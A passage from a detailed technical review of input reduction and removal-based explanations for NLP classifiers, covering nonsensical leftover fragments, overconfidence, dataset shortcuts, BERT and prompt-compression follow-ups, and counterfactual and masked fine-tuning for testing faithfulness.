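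The study didn't measure how well people do with no question at all, so we can't say how much the fragments contributed to the scores of 31.72 and 40.60. Some of each score presumably comes from guessing. A worker who sees a paragraph about one event and the word "Where" can mark the most prominent place name, and a worker who sees a picture of a cloudy sky can guess "yes".

The preference results are close to 50 per cent, with VQA as the clearest exception. If workers made one choice for each of 200 examples, chance alone would rarely produce a figure above 57 per cent, so they probably saw some sense in the VQA fragments. For SNLI, identical pairs of fragments would move the result towards 50 per cent, unless the researchers excluded them, which they don't mention. When a seven-word hypothesis shrinks to one word, random deletion leaves the same word one time in seven, and workers can then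 only guess.

More importantly, Feng and colleagues don't report how often the random fragments also kept the model's prediction. If "Tesla", "money" and "on" would all have produced the same answer as "did", we would learn very little about "did" from the fact that it was the word left over. The result would mainly show that the model barely needs the question.

### The same fragments in another model

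Fragments that one network treats as complete sentences might not have the same effect on another. To check, Feng and colleagues used BiMPM to reduce SNLI inputs, then gave fifty of the reduced inputs from each of the three classes to a different network, the Decomposable Attention Model. It made the same prediction as BiMPM for 122 of the 150 (81.3 per cent). A network that always gave the same label would have matched on 50.

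This makes a quirk of BiMPM an unlikely explanation and suggests the cause is something the networks share, such as their training data. But the test covers only one task and one pair of networks.

The experiments show that a very short fragment can preserve a model's prediction even when most people can't use it to reach the same answer. But input reduction only checks whether the prediction stays the same, so it doesn't show that DrQA relied on "did" when it read the full question about Tesla. The model may have used "Astor's money" when those words were there, and chosen the most likely answer in the paragraph when they were gone.

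### Repetitions with BERT

A limited search found no direct repetition of the whole experiment, with its human studies, on a pretrained transformer or an instruction-tuned model (one further trained to follow requests). There are partial repetitions on BERT.

The closest comes from Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They set out to show that a developer can doctor a model's gradients to hide what it relies on, and they ran input reduction on ordinary BERT classifiers for comparison. They counted stop words, meaning very common words such as "the" and "did", among the words that survived:

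| Task | Stop words among surviving words, beam of 1 | Inputs reduced to stop words only, beam of 1 | Stop words among surviving words, beam of 3 | Inputs reduced to stop words only, beam of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21.7% | 4.8% | 16.5% | 12.8% |
| SNLI | 16.0% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| SQuAD | 24.2% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 0.4% |

On this evidence, "did" is not a typical leftover for BERT. Only about one SQuAD question in a thousand shrank to only stop words with a beam of 1, and four in a thousand with a beam of 3. Stop words are common in ordinary questions (five of the nine words in the Broncos question), so reduction seems to remove them more readily than other words. The two percentages would be equal if every input shrank to one token. They are fairly close for sentiment with a beam of 3, which suggests that many of those sentences became very short. They are far apart for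 SQuAD, so more tokens probably survived, though a leftover question mark would also widen the gap.

These figures don't show whether people could use the BERT fragments, since a content word on its own can be just as useless as a stop word. For example, DrQA needed only "Experiments?" from "What did Tesla establish following his Colorado experiments?" The procedures also differed. Feng and colleagues shortened the SNLI hypothesis, while Wang, Tuyls and colleagues shortened the premise and defined a word's score by its absolute value. A word that counts strongly against the prediction therefore ranks as important and stays, whereas Feng and colleagues would delete it early.

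*Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) reports more favourable results. It applied input reduction to BERT models that judge sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service, and used the remaining words to look for the causes of errors. Most of the reduced inputs it discusses could be interpreted meaningfully, but the researchers chose and judged these examples themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a test with crowd workers. Still, results from 2017 models on paired inputs may not carry over to every task.

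Other evidence suggests that BERT did not solve the underlying problem. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) applied nine kinds of destructive change to inputs for sentence-pair, paraphrase and sentiment tasks. It concludes that models of the BERT family treat invalid text as meaningful and do not distinguish it from valid text. The study did not repeatedly delete the least important word, so it supports the general finding about nonsense inputs but does not replicate the deletion experiment.

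### Shortened prompts for instruction-tuned models

With instruction-tuned models, the closest work is on shortening prompts, usually to save computation. The stopping rule is one obstacle to repeating the experiment directly. DrQA has to mark some span whatever the question, but a chat model that receives only "did" and a paragraph can ask what the user means, and an investigator would have to count that as a changed answer. Deletion might therefore stop earlier and leave longer questions simply because the model can ask for clarification.

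*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) comes nearest to the original criterion, because it removes text only as long as the output keeps its content. It shortened few-shot prompts, which contain a few worked examples of the task. On average, 65.3 per cent of the characters could be removed, with a range from 38.4 per cent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. The paper considers model size the dominant factor. The two largest models did tolerate the most removal, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model tolerated more than the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, averaging 51.7 per cent against 44.1. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.5, which makes the output more random, increased the removable share by 11.3 points for Mistral and lowered it by 14.7 for Qwen-2.5-32b.

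A capable model may need few examples, so removing most of them is much less remarkable than removing a question. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) shortens the question itself in steps, each with a stricter filter. But it selects words by part of speech, so it doesn't test whether a model can do without the words that have low importance scores.

Shortening a prompt can even improve results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, compared six compression methods on 13 datasets and found that moderate compression raised performance on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, produced prompts that they call gibberish. Their program copies a prompt, deletes one to four random tokens from each copy, keeps the copies that score best on a small set of examples, and repeats.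 For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, deleting 52.9 per cent of the prompt raised average accuracy on six classification tasks from 69.6 to 77.5 per cent.

An earlier model, InstructGPT, provides a readable example. These are its accuracies on arithmetic problems with three versions of the same instruction and with none:

| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we have the right answer. | 81.5% |
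| Let's work out step by step to be sure we have the right answer. | 85.3% |
| Let's work out step by step sure we right answer. | 86.7% |
| (none) | 17.7% |

The shortest instruction is ungrammatical but easy to understand, unlike "did". The shortened classification prompts also tended to keep the label names, and removing those names lowered accuracy slightly on average, so some of the remaining words are there for an obvious reason.

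Wang, Hu and Bing shortened the prompt to raise accuracy, whereas input reduction shortens the text to be classified while keeping the prediction unchanged. The researchers tested importance scores as a guide to deletion, using GPT-2, and judged them ineffective. Gradient times input reached 66.8 per cent accuracy on film-review sentiment and 75.1 on telling subjective from objective sentences, slightly below the 68.1 and 75.9 reached by a simple search that tried deletions directly. The difference was substantial only on five-level restaurant and shop reviews, at 33.9 against 39.9. The scores were at a disadvantage because they were calculated only once, while input reduction recalculates them after every deletion.

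Only one of these studies compares people with a model on the same unreadable text. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to rewrite documents as briefly as possible for another model, without regard for human readers. The rewritten texts mix abbreviations, several languages, logical symbols and emoji. Llama-3-8B's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose from 9.6 on the originals to 176.6 on the rewritten versions. University students and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 30 multiple-choice questions about ten passages. The students did worse with the rewritten text than with the originals, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high.

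This resembles the finding of Feng and colleagues, but people struggle with the two kinds of text for different reasons. The rewritten documents still contain the facts, in a code that Gemini can read and most students can't, so Gemini's success shows skill at decoding. The question "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is easy to read but lacks the team's name. DrQA's answer stayed the same, which shows that it failed to detect that a fact was missing.

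How well compressed text works depends on which model wrote it and which model reads it. On 214 questions about long passages, a DeepSeek model scored 94.4 per cent with the original text, 90.2 per cent with text compressed by GPT-5.4, and 69.6 per cent with text compressed by Kimi, another language model.

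## Why are the remaining words nonsensical?

Input reduction doesn't check whether a person could understand the words it leaves. Nonsensical leftovers like "did" are therefore always possible, but that doesn't explain why a trained model responds to them as it does. Feng and colleagues mainly attribute the leftovers to the model's overconfidence, and add that importance scores change as words are removed. Other researchers have found clues in training data that let a model predict the answer from a word or two. Each explanation accounts for only some of the leftovers.

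### Overconfidence

Training pushes a classifier to give the correct label a high probability. The training examples are complete sentences, so training doesn't reward the model for being unsure about nonsensical ones. Feng and colleagues argue that this is why the model stays confident when a question is reduced to gibberish. They compare the remaining words to "rubbish examples" in computer vision, such as images of pure noise that a network confidently assigns to a class.

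They tested this by changing the training. They ran input reduction on every training example, collected the shortest fragments, and trained their existing models further to maximise

Σ log f(y|x) + λ Σ H(f(·|x̃)).

The first sum runs over ordinary examples x with their correct labels y, and the second over the fragments x̃. H is entropy, −Σ p·log p over the labels, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. With three labels, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, and three equal probabilities have the maximum, 1.10. The first term keeps the model accurate on full inputs, and the second rewards it for spreading its probability evenly on fragments. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

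Feng and colleagues then repeated input reduction and the tests with crowd workers. Each cell gives the result before and after the extra training:

| Task | Model accuracy on full inputs | Average words left | People's score on reduced inputs | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 | 53.70 → 62.75 |
| SNLI, entailment | 85.71 → 85.72 (all labels) | 1.50 → 2.20 (all labels) | 27.66 → 32.37 | 42.31 → 50.62 |
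| SNLI, neutral | | | 52.66 → 50.50 | 50.64 → 58.94 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | | 60.60 → 63.90 | 49.87 → 56.92 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 | 61.60 → 61.88 |

The models stayed about as accurate, and the leftover fragments got longer. For the question about Astor's money, the leftover changed from "did" to "spend Astor money on?", and the model's confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.52. People regained about 41 per cent of the accuracy they had lost to reduction on SQuAD and 32 per cent on VQA. They gained little on SNLI, where the sum of their accuracies on the three labels rose from 140.9 to 146.8, against 208.0 with full inputs. Some leftovers were no better than before. "What is the man riding" had shrunk to "man riding" and now shrank to "what riding".

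Longer fragments are easier to understand whichever words they contain, so length probably explains some of the human gains. The preference test controls for length, because the random fragments were as long as the reduced ones. Workers' preference for the reduced version rose clearly on SQuAD and two of the SNLI labels, but it rose only to about 50% on entailment and didn't change on VQA.

As a control, Feng and colleagues gave the models the same extra training with randomly shortened inputs, again rewarding them for being unsure. Neither the models' accuracy nor the length of the leftovers improved, which shows that the choice of fragments mattered.

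Entropy training works, at least for questions, but that doesn't prove that overconfidence was the cause. Input reduction stops only when the top label changes, however low the confidence falls. A model that gives three labels probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 is very unsure but still has a top label. Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfidence, divides all the raw scores by the same number before softmax. Dividing raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 by 3 lowers the top probability from 0.84 to 0.53 but doesn't change the top label. Overconfidence can explain why DrQA's confidence is 0.91 for "did", but not why it selects the same answer. Entropy training probably lengthens the fragments by making the label probabilities nearly equal, so that one more deletion is enough to change the top label.

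It is also debatable whether the model is overconfident on reduced inputs. A calibrated model is right about 90 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.90. Input reduction keeps the model's answer the same, whether right or wrong, so the model is correct on the reduced inputs exactly as often as on the full ones. High confidence is justified on these selected inputs, though it would be excessive on most other fragments of the same length.

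Overfitting is a common explanation for overconfidence, since a network can keep lowering its training loss by making its probabilities more extreme. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by running input reduction on versions of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data. The early versions behaved much like the final one, so stopping training sooner wouldn't help.

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, tested whether pretrained models leave more sensible fragments. Other researchers had found such models to be better calibrated, even on unfamiliar kinds of text. Longpre and colleagues repeated the question-answering part of the experiment with DrQA, BERT and another pretrained transformer, XLNet. They set aside 2,000 questions from each of several collections, and these are the average lengths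 in tokens for six of them:

| Collection | Full question | Left by BERT | Left by XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 11.54 | 2.32 | 2.65 |
| HotpotQA | 18.96 | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| NewsQA | 7.59 | 2.08 | 1.80 |
| Natural Questions | 9.17 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA | 15.68 | 2.33 | 1.80 |
| SearchQA | 17.43 | 1.81 | 1.05 |

DrQA's fragments on SQuAD averaged 2.04 tokens, so pretraining made almost no difference to their length. Longpre and colleagues conclude that poor calibration doesn't explain the fragments. Their test is indirect, though, because a model can be well calibrated on news articles and still badly calibrated on two-word questions. They also found that BERT was more confident on the SQuAD fragment than on the full question in 85 per cent of cases, which looks more like evidence of overconfidence. The procedure inflates that figure, since each step deletes the word whose removal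 leaves the model most confident.

They also report that people found the fragments from BERT and XLNet no easier to interpret than DrQA's, but this comparison mixes two measures. They list 31.7 for DrQA and 32.0 for BERT as percentages of exact answers, although the original study gives the 31.7 as an F1 score. People reading BERT's fragments had an F1 score of 41.6, so those fragments may have been somewhat more useful than DrQA's. The two groups of readers also scored differently with full questions, at 80.6 and 91.2.

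More recent evidence suggests that confidence on damaged text depends on the type of model. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) gave corrupted problems to a diffusion language model and to an autoregressive one, which generates text from left to right. The diffusion model made 232 errors, all with high confidence. Its confidence averaged 0.983 on errors and 0.986 on correct answers. The autoregressive model reached a confidence of 0.9 on only 34 per cent of its errors, but its average confidence was also similar for errors (0.887) and correct answers (0.901). When asked, both models reconstructed the undamaged problem about equally well. A model that answers damaged text confidently may therefore be answering its own reconstruction of the text.

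### Scores that change with each deletion

Repeatedly deleting the word with the lowest leave-one-out score leaves nonsense, even though these scores are usually sensible for a full text. Feng and colleagues explain this by how the scores change as words are deleted. In one SQuAD paragraph, the company Death Wish Coffee wins a free commercial in a contest run by QuickBooks. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After "contest" is deleted, "advertisement" has the highest score. Deleting "QuickBooks" next drops "advertisement" from the highest score to the lowest, so it is deleted too, leaving "What company won free due to?"

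Made-up numbers show how this can happen:

| Words present | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| "advertisement" and "QuickBooks" | 0.90 |
| "advertisement" only | 0.88 |
| "QuickBooks" only | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.89 |

While both words are present, "advertisement" has an importance score of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and "QuickBooks" has a score of 0.02. Deleting "QuickBooks" barely changes the output, but the score for "advertisement" then falls to 0.88 − 0.89 = −0.01.

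Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. First-order sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes, and second-order sensitivity is how much the importance scores change. For a model F with input vector x, gradient g and a matrix H of second derivatives, a change δ in the input gives

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + Hδ.

A gradient heat map uses only g. If g·δ and the term with ½ are both close to zero but some entries of Hδ are large, the prediction stays the same while the heat map changes. For whole-word deletion, the counterpart of H is the interaction between two words, which is the drop from removing both minus the sum of their single scores. Here it is 0.01 − (0.40 + 0.02) = −0.41, which equals the change in the score of "advertisement".

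Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had shown something similar for images. They changed photographs too slightly for people to notice, and the highlighted region moved to quite different parts of the picture while the predicted label stayed the same. They attribute this to the many bends in the boundary between classes, which mean that a tiny step can reach a place where the gradient points in another direction. They had to search for changes that moved the highlighted region, whereas in the QuickBooks question the shift follows from deleting the least important word.

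The QuickBooks heat maps come from actual deletions, so this shift isn't an error of the gradient approximation. But we can't infer from one question how common such shifts are, and Feng and colleagues don't report how often a top-ranked word falls to the bottom. Shifts can also keep useful words from being deleted. Words tend to disappear together only if they depend on each other. If either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough for a positive label, deleting one raises the importance score of the other, which then stays in the input.

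Second-order sensitivity explains why a heat map of the full text poorly predicts which words will be left at the end, but not why the model keeps its answer when the others are removed. It also doesn't explain the Broncos question, where the team's name had the lowest score from the start.

### Shortcuts in the data

A model might keep its answer because its prediction never depended on most of the words. SNLI contains shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label without the reasoning the task is supposed to test. To create its hypotheses, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label 67.0 per cent of the time, compared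 with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

To contradict a caption about some activity, the workers often wrote that the person was sleeping. The word "sleeping" therefore suggests a contradiction whatever the caption is, and it is also the word that input reduction left from "a man is sleeping". This leftover looks reasonable to a person, but the model may be relying on the workers' habit without using the caption.

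Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The Decomposable Attention Model scored 92.4 per cent on the easy pairs and 69.4 per cent on the hard ones. The same model agreed with BiMPM on most of BiMPM's fragments, as we would expect if both had learned the same clues from SNLI.

Language models, like hurried crowd workers, leave such clues in the sentence pairs they write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on these pairs.

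However, the known clues don't explain every fragment. None of the five words most typical of contradiction appears in more than 3.2 per cent of contradictory hypotheses. The clues can even be typical of a different label from the one the model predicts. In SNLI, short hypotheses tend to be entailments, as do hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise. The fragment "dancing", paired with a premise about people dancing in the street, has both features, but BiMPM classified it as a contradiction.

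A leftover word can look meaningless in a single example and still carry information that the model has learned from other examples. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a BERT classifier the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1 per cent with the hypothesis alone to 74.6, so the classifier solved about 15 per cent of the previously unsolved pairs. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". No person would say that "camera" contradicts this, but the similar training examples with "camera" showed smiling children and were labelled "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis mentioned crying.

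In SQuAD, the paragraph alone is seldom enough to find the answer. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a network on SQuAD paragraphs paired with random questions. It reached an F1 score of 14.8, compared with 79.1 for the same network with the real questions.

A paragraph and one question word can be enough in some cases. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, give the example "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The paragraph contains one date, November 2014, and their model found it from "When" alone. They then cut every SQuAD question down to its first few tokens:

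| Part of the question shown | F1 score |
|---|---|
| First token | 14.9 |
| First two tokens | 25.0 |
| First four tokens | 44.6 |
| Full question | 77.2 |

One token did no better on average than Kaushik and Lipton's random questions, although the two studies used different networks. Input reduction preserves every answer with about two words, so the words it selects must do more to preserve the answer than the usual opening of a question does.

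Longpre and colleagues make a much stronger claim about the paragraph. They report that 40 per cent of the reduced SQuAD questions were empty, meaning that the model gave the same answer with no question at all. This is hard to reconcile with another figure they report. They compared two sets of random fragments that matched the reduced questions in length, and only 0.9 per cent of the pairs were identical. Two empty fragments are always identical, so at least 40 per cent of the pairs should have been identical unless they left the empty ones out or counted them as mismatches.

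Their main test of the shortcut explanation compares models trained on different collections. Many fragments made with one model also worked on a model trained on another group's questions, which would not be expected if they exploited habits peculiar to one group of question writers. A BERT model trained on NewsQA scored 78.2 on full SQuAD questions, 61.3 on questions reduced to fragments with the SQuAD-trained model, and 22.8 on random fragments of the same length. Averaged over all combinations, the reduced questions closed 46.6 per cent of the gap between random fragments and full questions.

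Longpre and colleagues infer that the fragments do not result from bias in one dataset and may contain generally useful signals. The first conclusion is well supported for clues specific to one dataset, but shortcuts common to the whole task would also transfer between datasets. All of these datasets ask models to mark an answer in a passage, and several used crowd workers who wrote questions about Wikipedia articles. In all of them, "who" points to a person's name, and whether using that clue counts as a shortcut or as knowledge of English depends on whether the passage names anyone else.

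Training a new model on the fragments alone is a more direct way to check whether they contain a real pattern, and research on images has done this. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only the 5 per cent of each picture's pixels that mattered most to a network. Four people who sorted these pictures into ten classes were right 19.2 per cent of the time on average. New networks trained and tested on the same pixels reached 92.5 per cent accuracy, the same as networks that used full images, compared with 50.3 per cent for networks that used random pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels carry real statistical patterns, so the original network's confidence wasn't merely a calibration error.

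This argument has a gap because the original network selected the pixels to support its own prediction, so the selection can reveal the prediction. In an extreme case, a selector could keep the top left corner of every cat picture, and a new network could recognise cats from the position of the pixels alone. A text classifier trained on reduced sentences would have the same problem. The experiment shows that the chosen pixels and their positions identify the label, but not that the original photographs contain those patterns independently of the selection.

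### A search without a test for readability

Feng and colleagues report that their beam search often found several fragments of the same minimum length. The procedure does not select among these for readability. Breaking ties by how probable each fragment is as English might give more readable leftovers from the same model.

The gradient is probably not the cause if Feng and colleagues are right that real deletions would have selected the same words, but they give no figures for this. Longpre and colleagues tried the deletions themselves, and DrQA's fragments came out slightly shorter. This offers some independent support because it shows that exact scores also lead to very short fragments, though it doesn't show that they lead to the same ones.

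The search matters because there are so many fragments to choose from. A ten-word question has 45 two-word fragments if the words stay in order. If each had a one-in-ten chance of preserving the answer, independently of the others, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one did. Real fragments aren't independent, and input reduction doesn't try them all, but it does search for the exceptional ones that preserve the answer.

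The SQuAD results of Longpre and colleagues show how much the search contributes. The figures for people come from 100 questions and those for BERT from 2,000:

| Question shown | People, F1 | BERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full question | 91.2 | 87.7 |
| Fragment left by input reduction | 41.6 | 87.7 |
| Random fragment of the same length | 26.5 | 26.4 |

BERT is better than people at answering the fragments that the search selected for BERT, but not at answering random fragments. Neither study ran the corresponding search on people, which would delete words for as long as a particular reader kept giving the same answer. That search would presumably find some very short questions too, such as "When" for a paragraph that contains only one date.

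These results also settle a doubt about the original experiment, which didn't report how often random fragments preserve a model's answer. For BERT on SQuAD, they usually don't. So the words left by input reduction affect the model differently from random words, even if they look random to people. They also help people a little, since readers scored 15 points higher with them than with random words.

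Different training runs often leave the same fragments, so the search isn't just picking up accidents of one run. Longpre and colleagues trained ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting points and compared their fragments in pairs. The fragments were identical in 33.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.9 per cent for random fragments. Some property of the questions, the paragraphs or the way BERT learns often makes the same odd words sufficient for different models.

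### What is at fault?

If nonsensical leftovers are a sign of a bad model, removing them should make the model better. Longpre and colleagues tried this with a version of the entropy training, mixing full and reduced questions in equal numbers. People's F1 score on BERT's fragments rose from 41.6 to 60.7. The models themselves did slightly worse on average:

| Test | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
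| New questions from the training collection | −0.2 |
| Twelve evaluation collections | −2.7 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, with distracting sentences added | −0.6 |

The changes varied widely. The model trained on SQuAD improved by 3.1 points on the adversarial test, while the one trained on SearchQA lost 5.9 points on the evaluation collections. For three of the six training collections, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop on the evaluation collections included zero. So readable fragments brought no general benefit. But a penalty on confidence may also disrupt other things the model has learned, so these results don't show that the unreadable signals were useful.

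Whether ignoring a missing word is a fault depends on what the model is for. Every question in these tests has an answer in the passage, and the model has to mark one, so giving the most likely answer to an incomplete question is sensible. But a system that answers a doctor's questions about a patient's records should detect that the name of the drug is missing. For that use, confidence that stays around 0.90 after "Broncos" is removed is a serious defect.

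Leave-one-out was fairly accurate in this case. It gave "Broncos" a low score, and deleting the word did leave the answer unchanged. But each score describes one deletion from the full text, so a list of low scores doesn't show that all of those words can be deleted at once. Carter and colleagues add that a faithful method should return nonsense if nonsense is what the model relies on, and a method that always returned sensible phrases would hide this reliance.

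The expectation that sufficient words should read well has the least support. People need enough words to work out what someone is asking, while a question-answering model already has the paragraph and must always choose a span from it. The word "when" alone doesn't tell a person what is being asked, but it is enough for the model if the paragraph contains only one date. A perfect reader who also had to choose a span would give the same answer, so an unreadable leftover is weak evidence of a fault. Changing words instead of deleting them could provide stronger evidence. If DrQA still answered "Stanford University" after someone replaced "Broncos" with "Panthers", its answer would not depend on which team the question is about.

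## Can a model be trained to treat missing words as normal?

Training a classifier on incomplete texts makes it much better at handling missing words, with little or no loss of accuracy on complete texts. The training is meant to answer an old objection to removal scores, which are supposed to measure how much a prediction depended on the information in the removed word. A model that has only seen complete sentences also reacts to the gap itself, so the score may partly reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the lost information.

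Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and 0.60 when a mask token replaces "superb". Suppose also that a version of the classifier that had learned to read masked text would give the masked review 0.75. The drop then splits into two parts:

0.90 − 0.60 = (0.90 − 0.75) + (0.75 − 0.60).

The information in "superb" accounts for 0.15, and the strangeness of the gap it leaves accounts for the other 0.15. Hase and colleagues don't accept this split, because the 0.75 comes from a different model. Their own objection is about how readers interpret the scores.

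### Scores that depend on chance

Hase and colleagues call removal scores "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect. For example, a reader may assume that the highlighted words led to the decision when the system picked them after deciding. Removal scores are misaligned because readers expect them to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's output for a text with gaps also depends on its random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the settings the developer chose. The same argument applies to tests that judge explanations by removing words.

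Hase and colleagues support their claim about what readers expect with reasoning, not a survey. They acknowledge that random starting weights also affect predictions for complete sentences, so the influence of chance is a matter of degree. They trained ten models on each collection of texts but don't report how much a given word's score varied among the ten, which would have shown how serious the problem is.

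### Training with words removed

The proposed remedy is counterfactual training. Each text appears twice in its training batch, once complete and once with tokens removed at random. The shortened copy keeps the original label and 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens.

A model trained on texts that keep their labels even after the words that justified them are removed learns how often each label goes with the words that remain. If 60 per cent of the reviews that shrink to "the acting is" were positive, the best prediction for that fragment is 0.60. This training also fixes the problem in the earlier example, where a classifier for single words gave a lone mask token 0.7 in one training run and 0.3 in another. If 55 per cent of the training words are positive, both runs should learn to output about 0.55 for the mask token. A word with an output of 0.95 then scores about 0.40 in both runs.

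In tests with BERT on SNLI, counterfactual training raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also meant that how the tokens were removed made almost no difference. The only significant difference Hase and colleagues mention is 2.23 points between editing the attention mask and using a zero vector, with 80 per cent of the tokens removed.

They then trained BERT models on six collections, with and without counterfactual training, and looked for the tokens whose removal most lowered the probability of the predicted label. The table shows accuracy on complete texts for the best model of each kind, and the average drop in probability that parallel local search achieved:

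| Collection | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, counterfactual training | Drop, ordinary training | Drop, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8 | 85.1 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| BoolQ | 74.2 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| FEVER | 89.7 | 89.7 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 69.0 | 67.8 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.8 | 57.4 | 56.3 | 38.7 |

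Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average. The drops in probability from removing words shrank on all six datasets, including by 25 points on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues take this as support for their argument, because it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the probability towards zero when the model hasn't been trained on text with missing words.

Another possible explanation is that the trained models rely on more words, so removing a fixed number of them does less damage. Counterfactual training rewards a model for using whatever evidence is left, so a model that used to rely on "superb" alone may learn to use "brilliant" as well. If this were the only explanation, the trained models should also be more confident when they see only a few words.

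On SNLI, the opposite happened. Hase and colleagues kept 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens, using random search to find the sets that best preserved the model's confidence. With these sets, the ordinary models were on average 1.5 points more confident than on the full text, while the counterfactually trained models were 15.4 points less confident. This favours their explanation, at least for SNLI. It also suggests that ordinary training partly explains why input reduction can leave so little text. On the other collections, confidence on the kept words changed much less, so those results fit either explanation.

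Ordinary models therefore look easier to explain, because a search can find a few words with large effects. Hase and colleagues argue that this is no reason to prefer them, since the apparent ease comes from how these models happen to react to unfamiliar inputs.

Counterfactual training removes words at random, but an explanation method removes particular words. Training on the removals a method would make could take up to 1,000 times as many forward passes, and the right removals might change with every weight update. Hase and colleagues tried this on a small scale, for instance only during the last pass through the data, and the resulting models sometimes behaved much like ordinary models.

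### A classifier built to be tested

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use similar training to create a classifier whose explanations take little computation to test. They used two sizes of RoBERTa and 16 datasets. RoBERTa's original training masked only a small share of each text, and later training on complete sentences can undo the effect of that masking.

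Their version, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, it picks a random masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and masks that share of the tokens at random. Madsen and colleagues found no loss of performance on complete texts, although training took about twice as many passes through the data. On two collections of artificial stories with questions, up to three runs out of five were unstable, but only for the larger model. Training on masked texts alone lowered performance, so the intact half is necessary.

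One way to test whether a model treats missing words as normal is to mask every token. The input then contains no information except its length, so a model that handles gaps well should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common label, which is right 62 per cent of the time on BoolQ. Ordinary models did worse than this baseline, and models with masked fine-tuning roughly matched it.

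For partly masked texts, nobody knows what the accuracy should be. Madsen and colleagues therefore used MaSF, a statistical test from computer vision that examines the model's internal values:

1. Run the model on randomly masked validation texts. For each dimension of each layer, record the largest value at any position in the text.
2. Run the model on a masked test text and calculate a p-value for each dimension, which is small if the value is unusually high or low compared with the recorded ones.
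3. Combine the p-values into one for the text, and then combine the texts into one p-value for the whole test set.

Combining the p-values takes care because a model has thousands of dimensions, and a few will look unusual by chance. One formula, Simes's method, sorts N p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by N, the next by N/2, and so on, and takes the lowest product. For p-values of 0.01, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, the products are 0.04, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, so the combined value is 0.04.

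Madsen and colleagues ran this test separately for each explanation method, because masking the words a method picks might leave stranger texts than random masking does. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. On a few datasets, even these models failed when every token was masked. Madsen and colleagues attribute those failures to the test, since very few validation texts were masked completely.

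They point out that passing doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar. The test could also miss an odd combination of individually ordinary values. And it doesn't measure whether outputs for masked text still vary between training runs, which is the issue in the argument about social misalignment.

### Measuring faithfulness by masking

With such a model, an investigator can test an explanation method without further training. The investigator masks the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest importance scores, recalculates the scores on the masked text, masks the next 10 per cent, and continues until every token is masked. If performance falls faster than with random masking, the method has identified words that matter to this model. Recalculating is important when words are redundant.

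The result is the area between the two performance curves, as a percentage of the area for an ideal method that would bring performance down to the fully masked level at once. Here is a small example with only three points:

| Share masked | Accuracy, random masking | Accuracy, highest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

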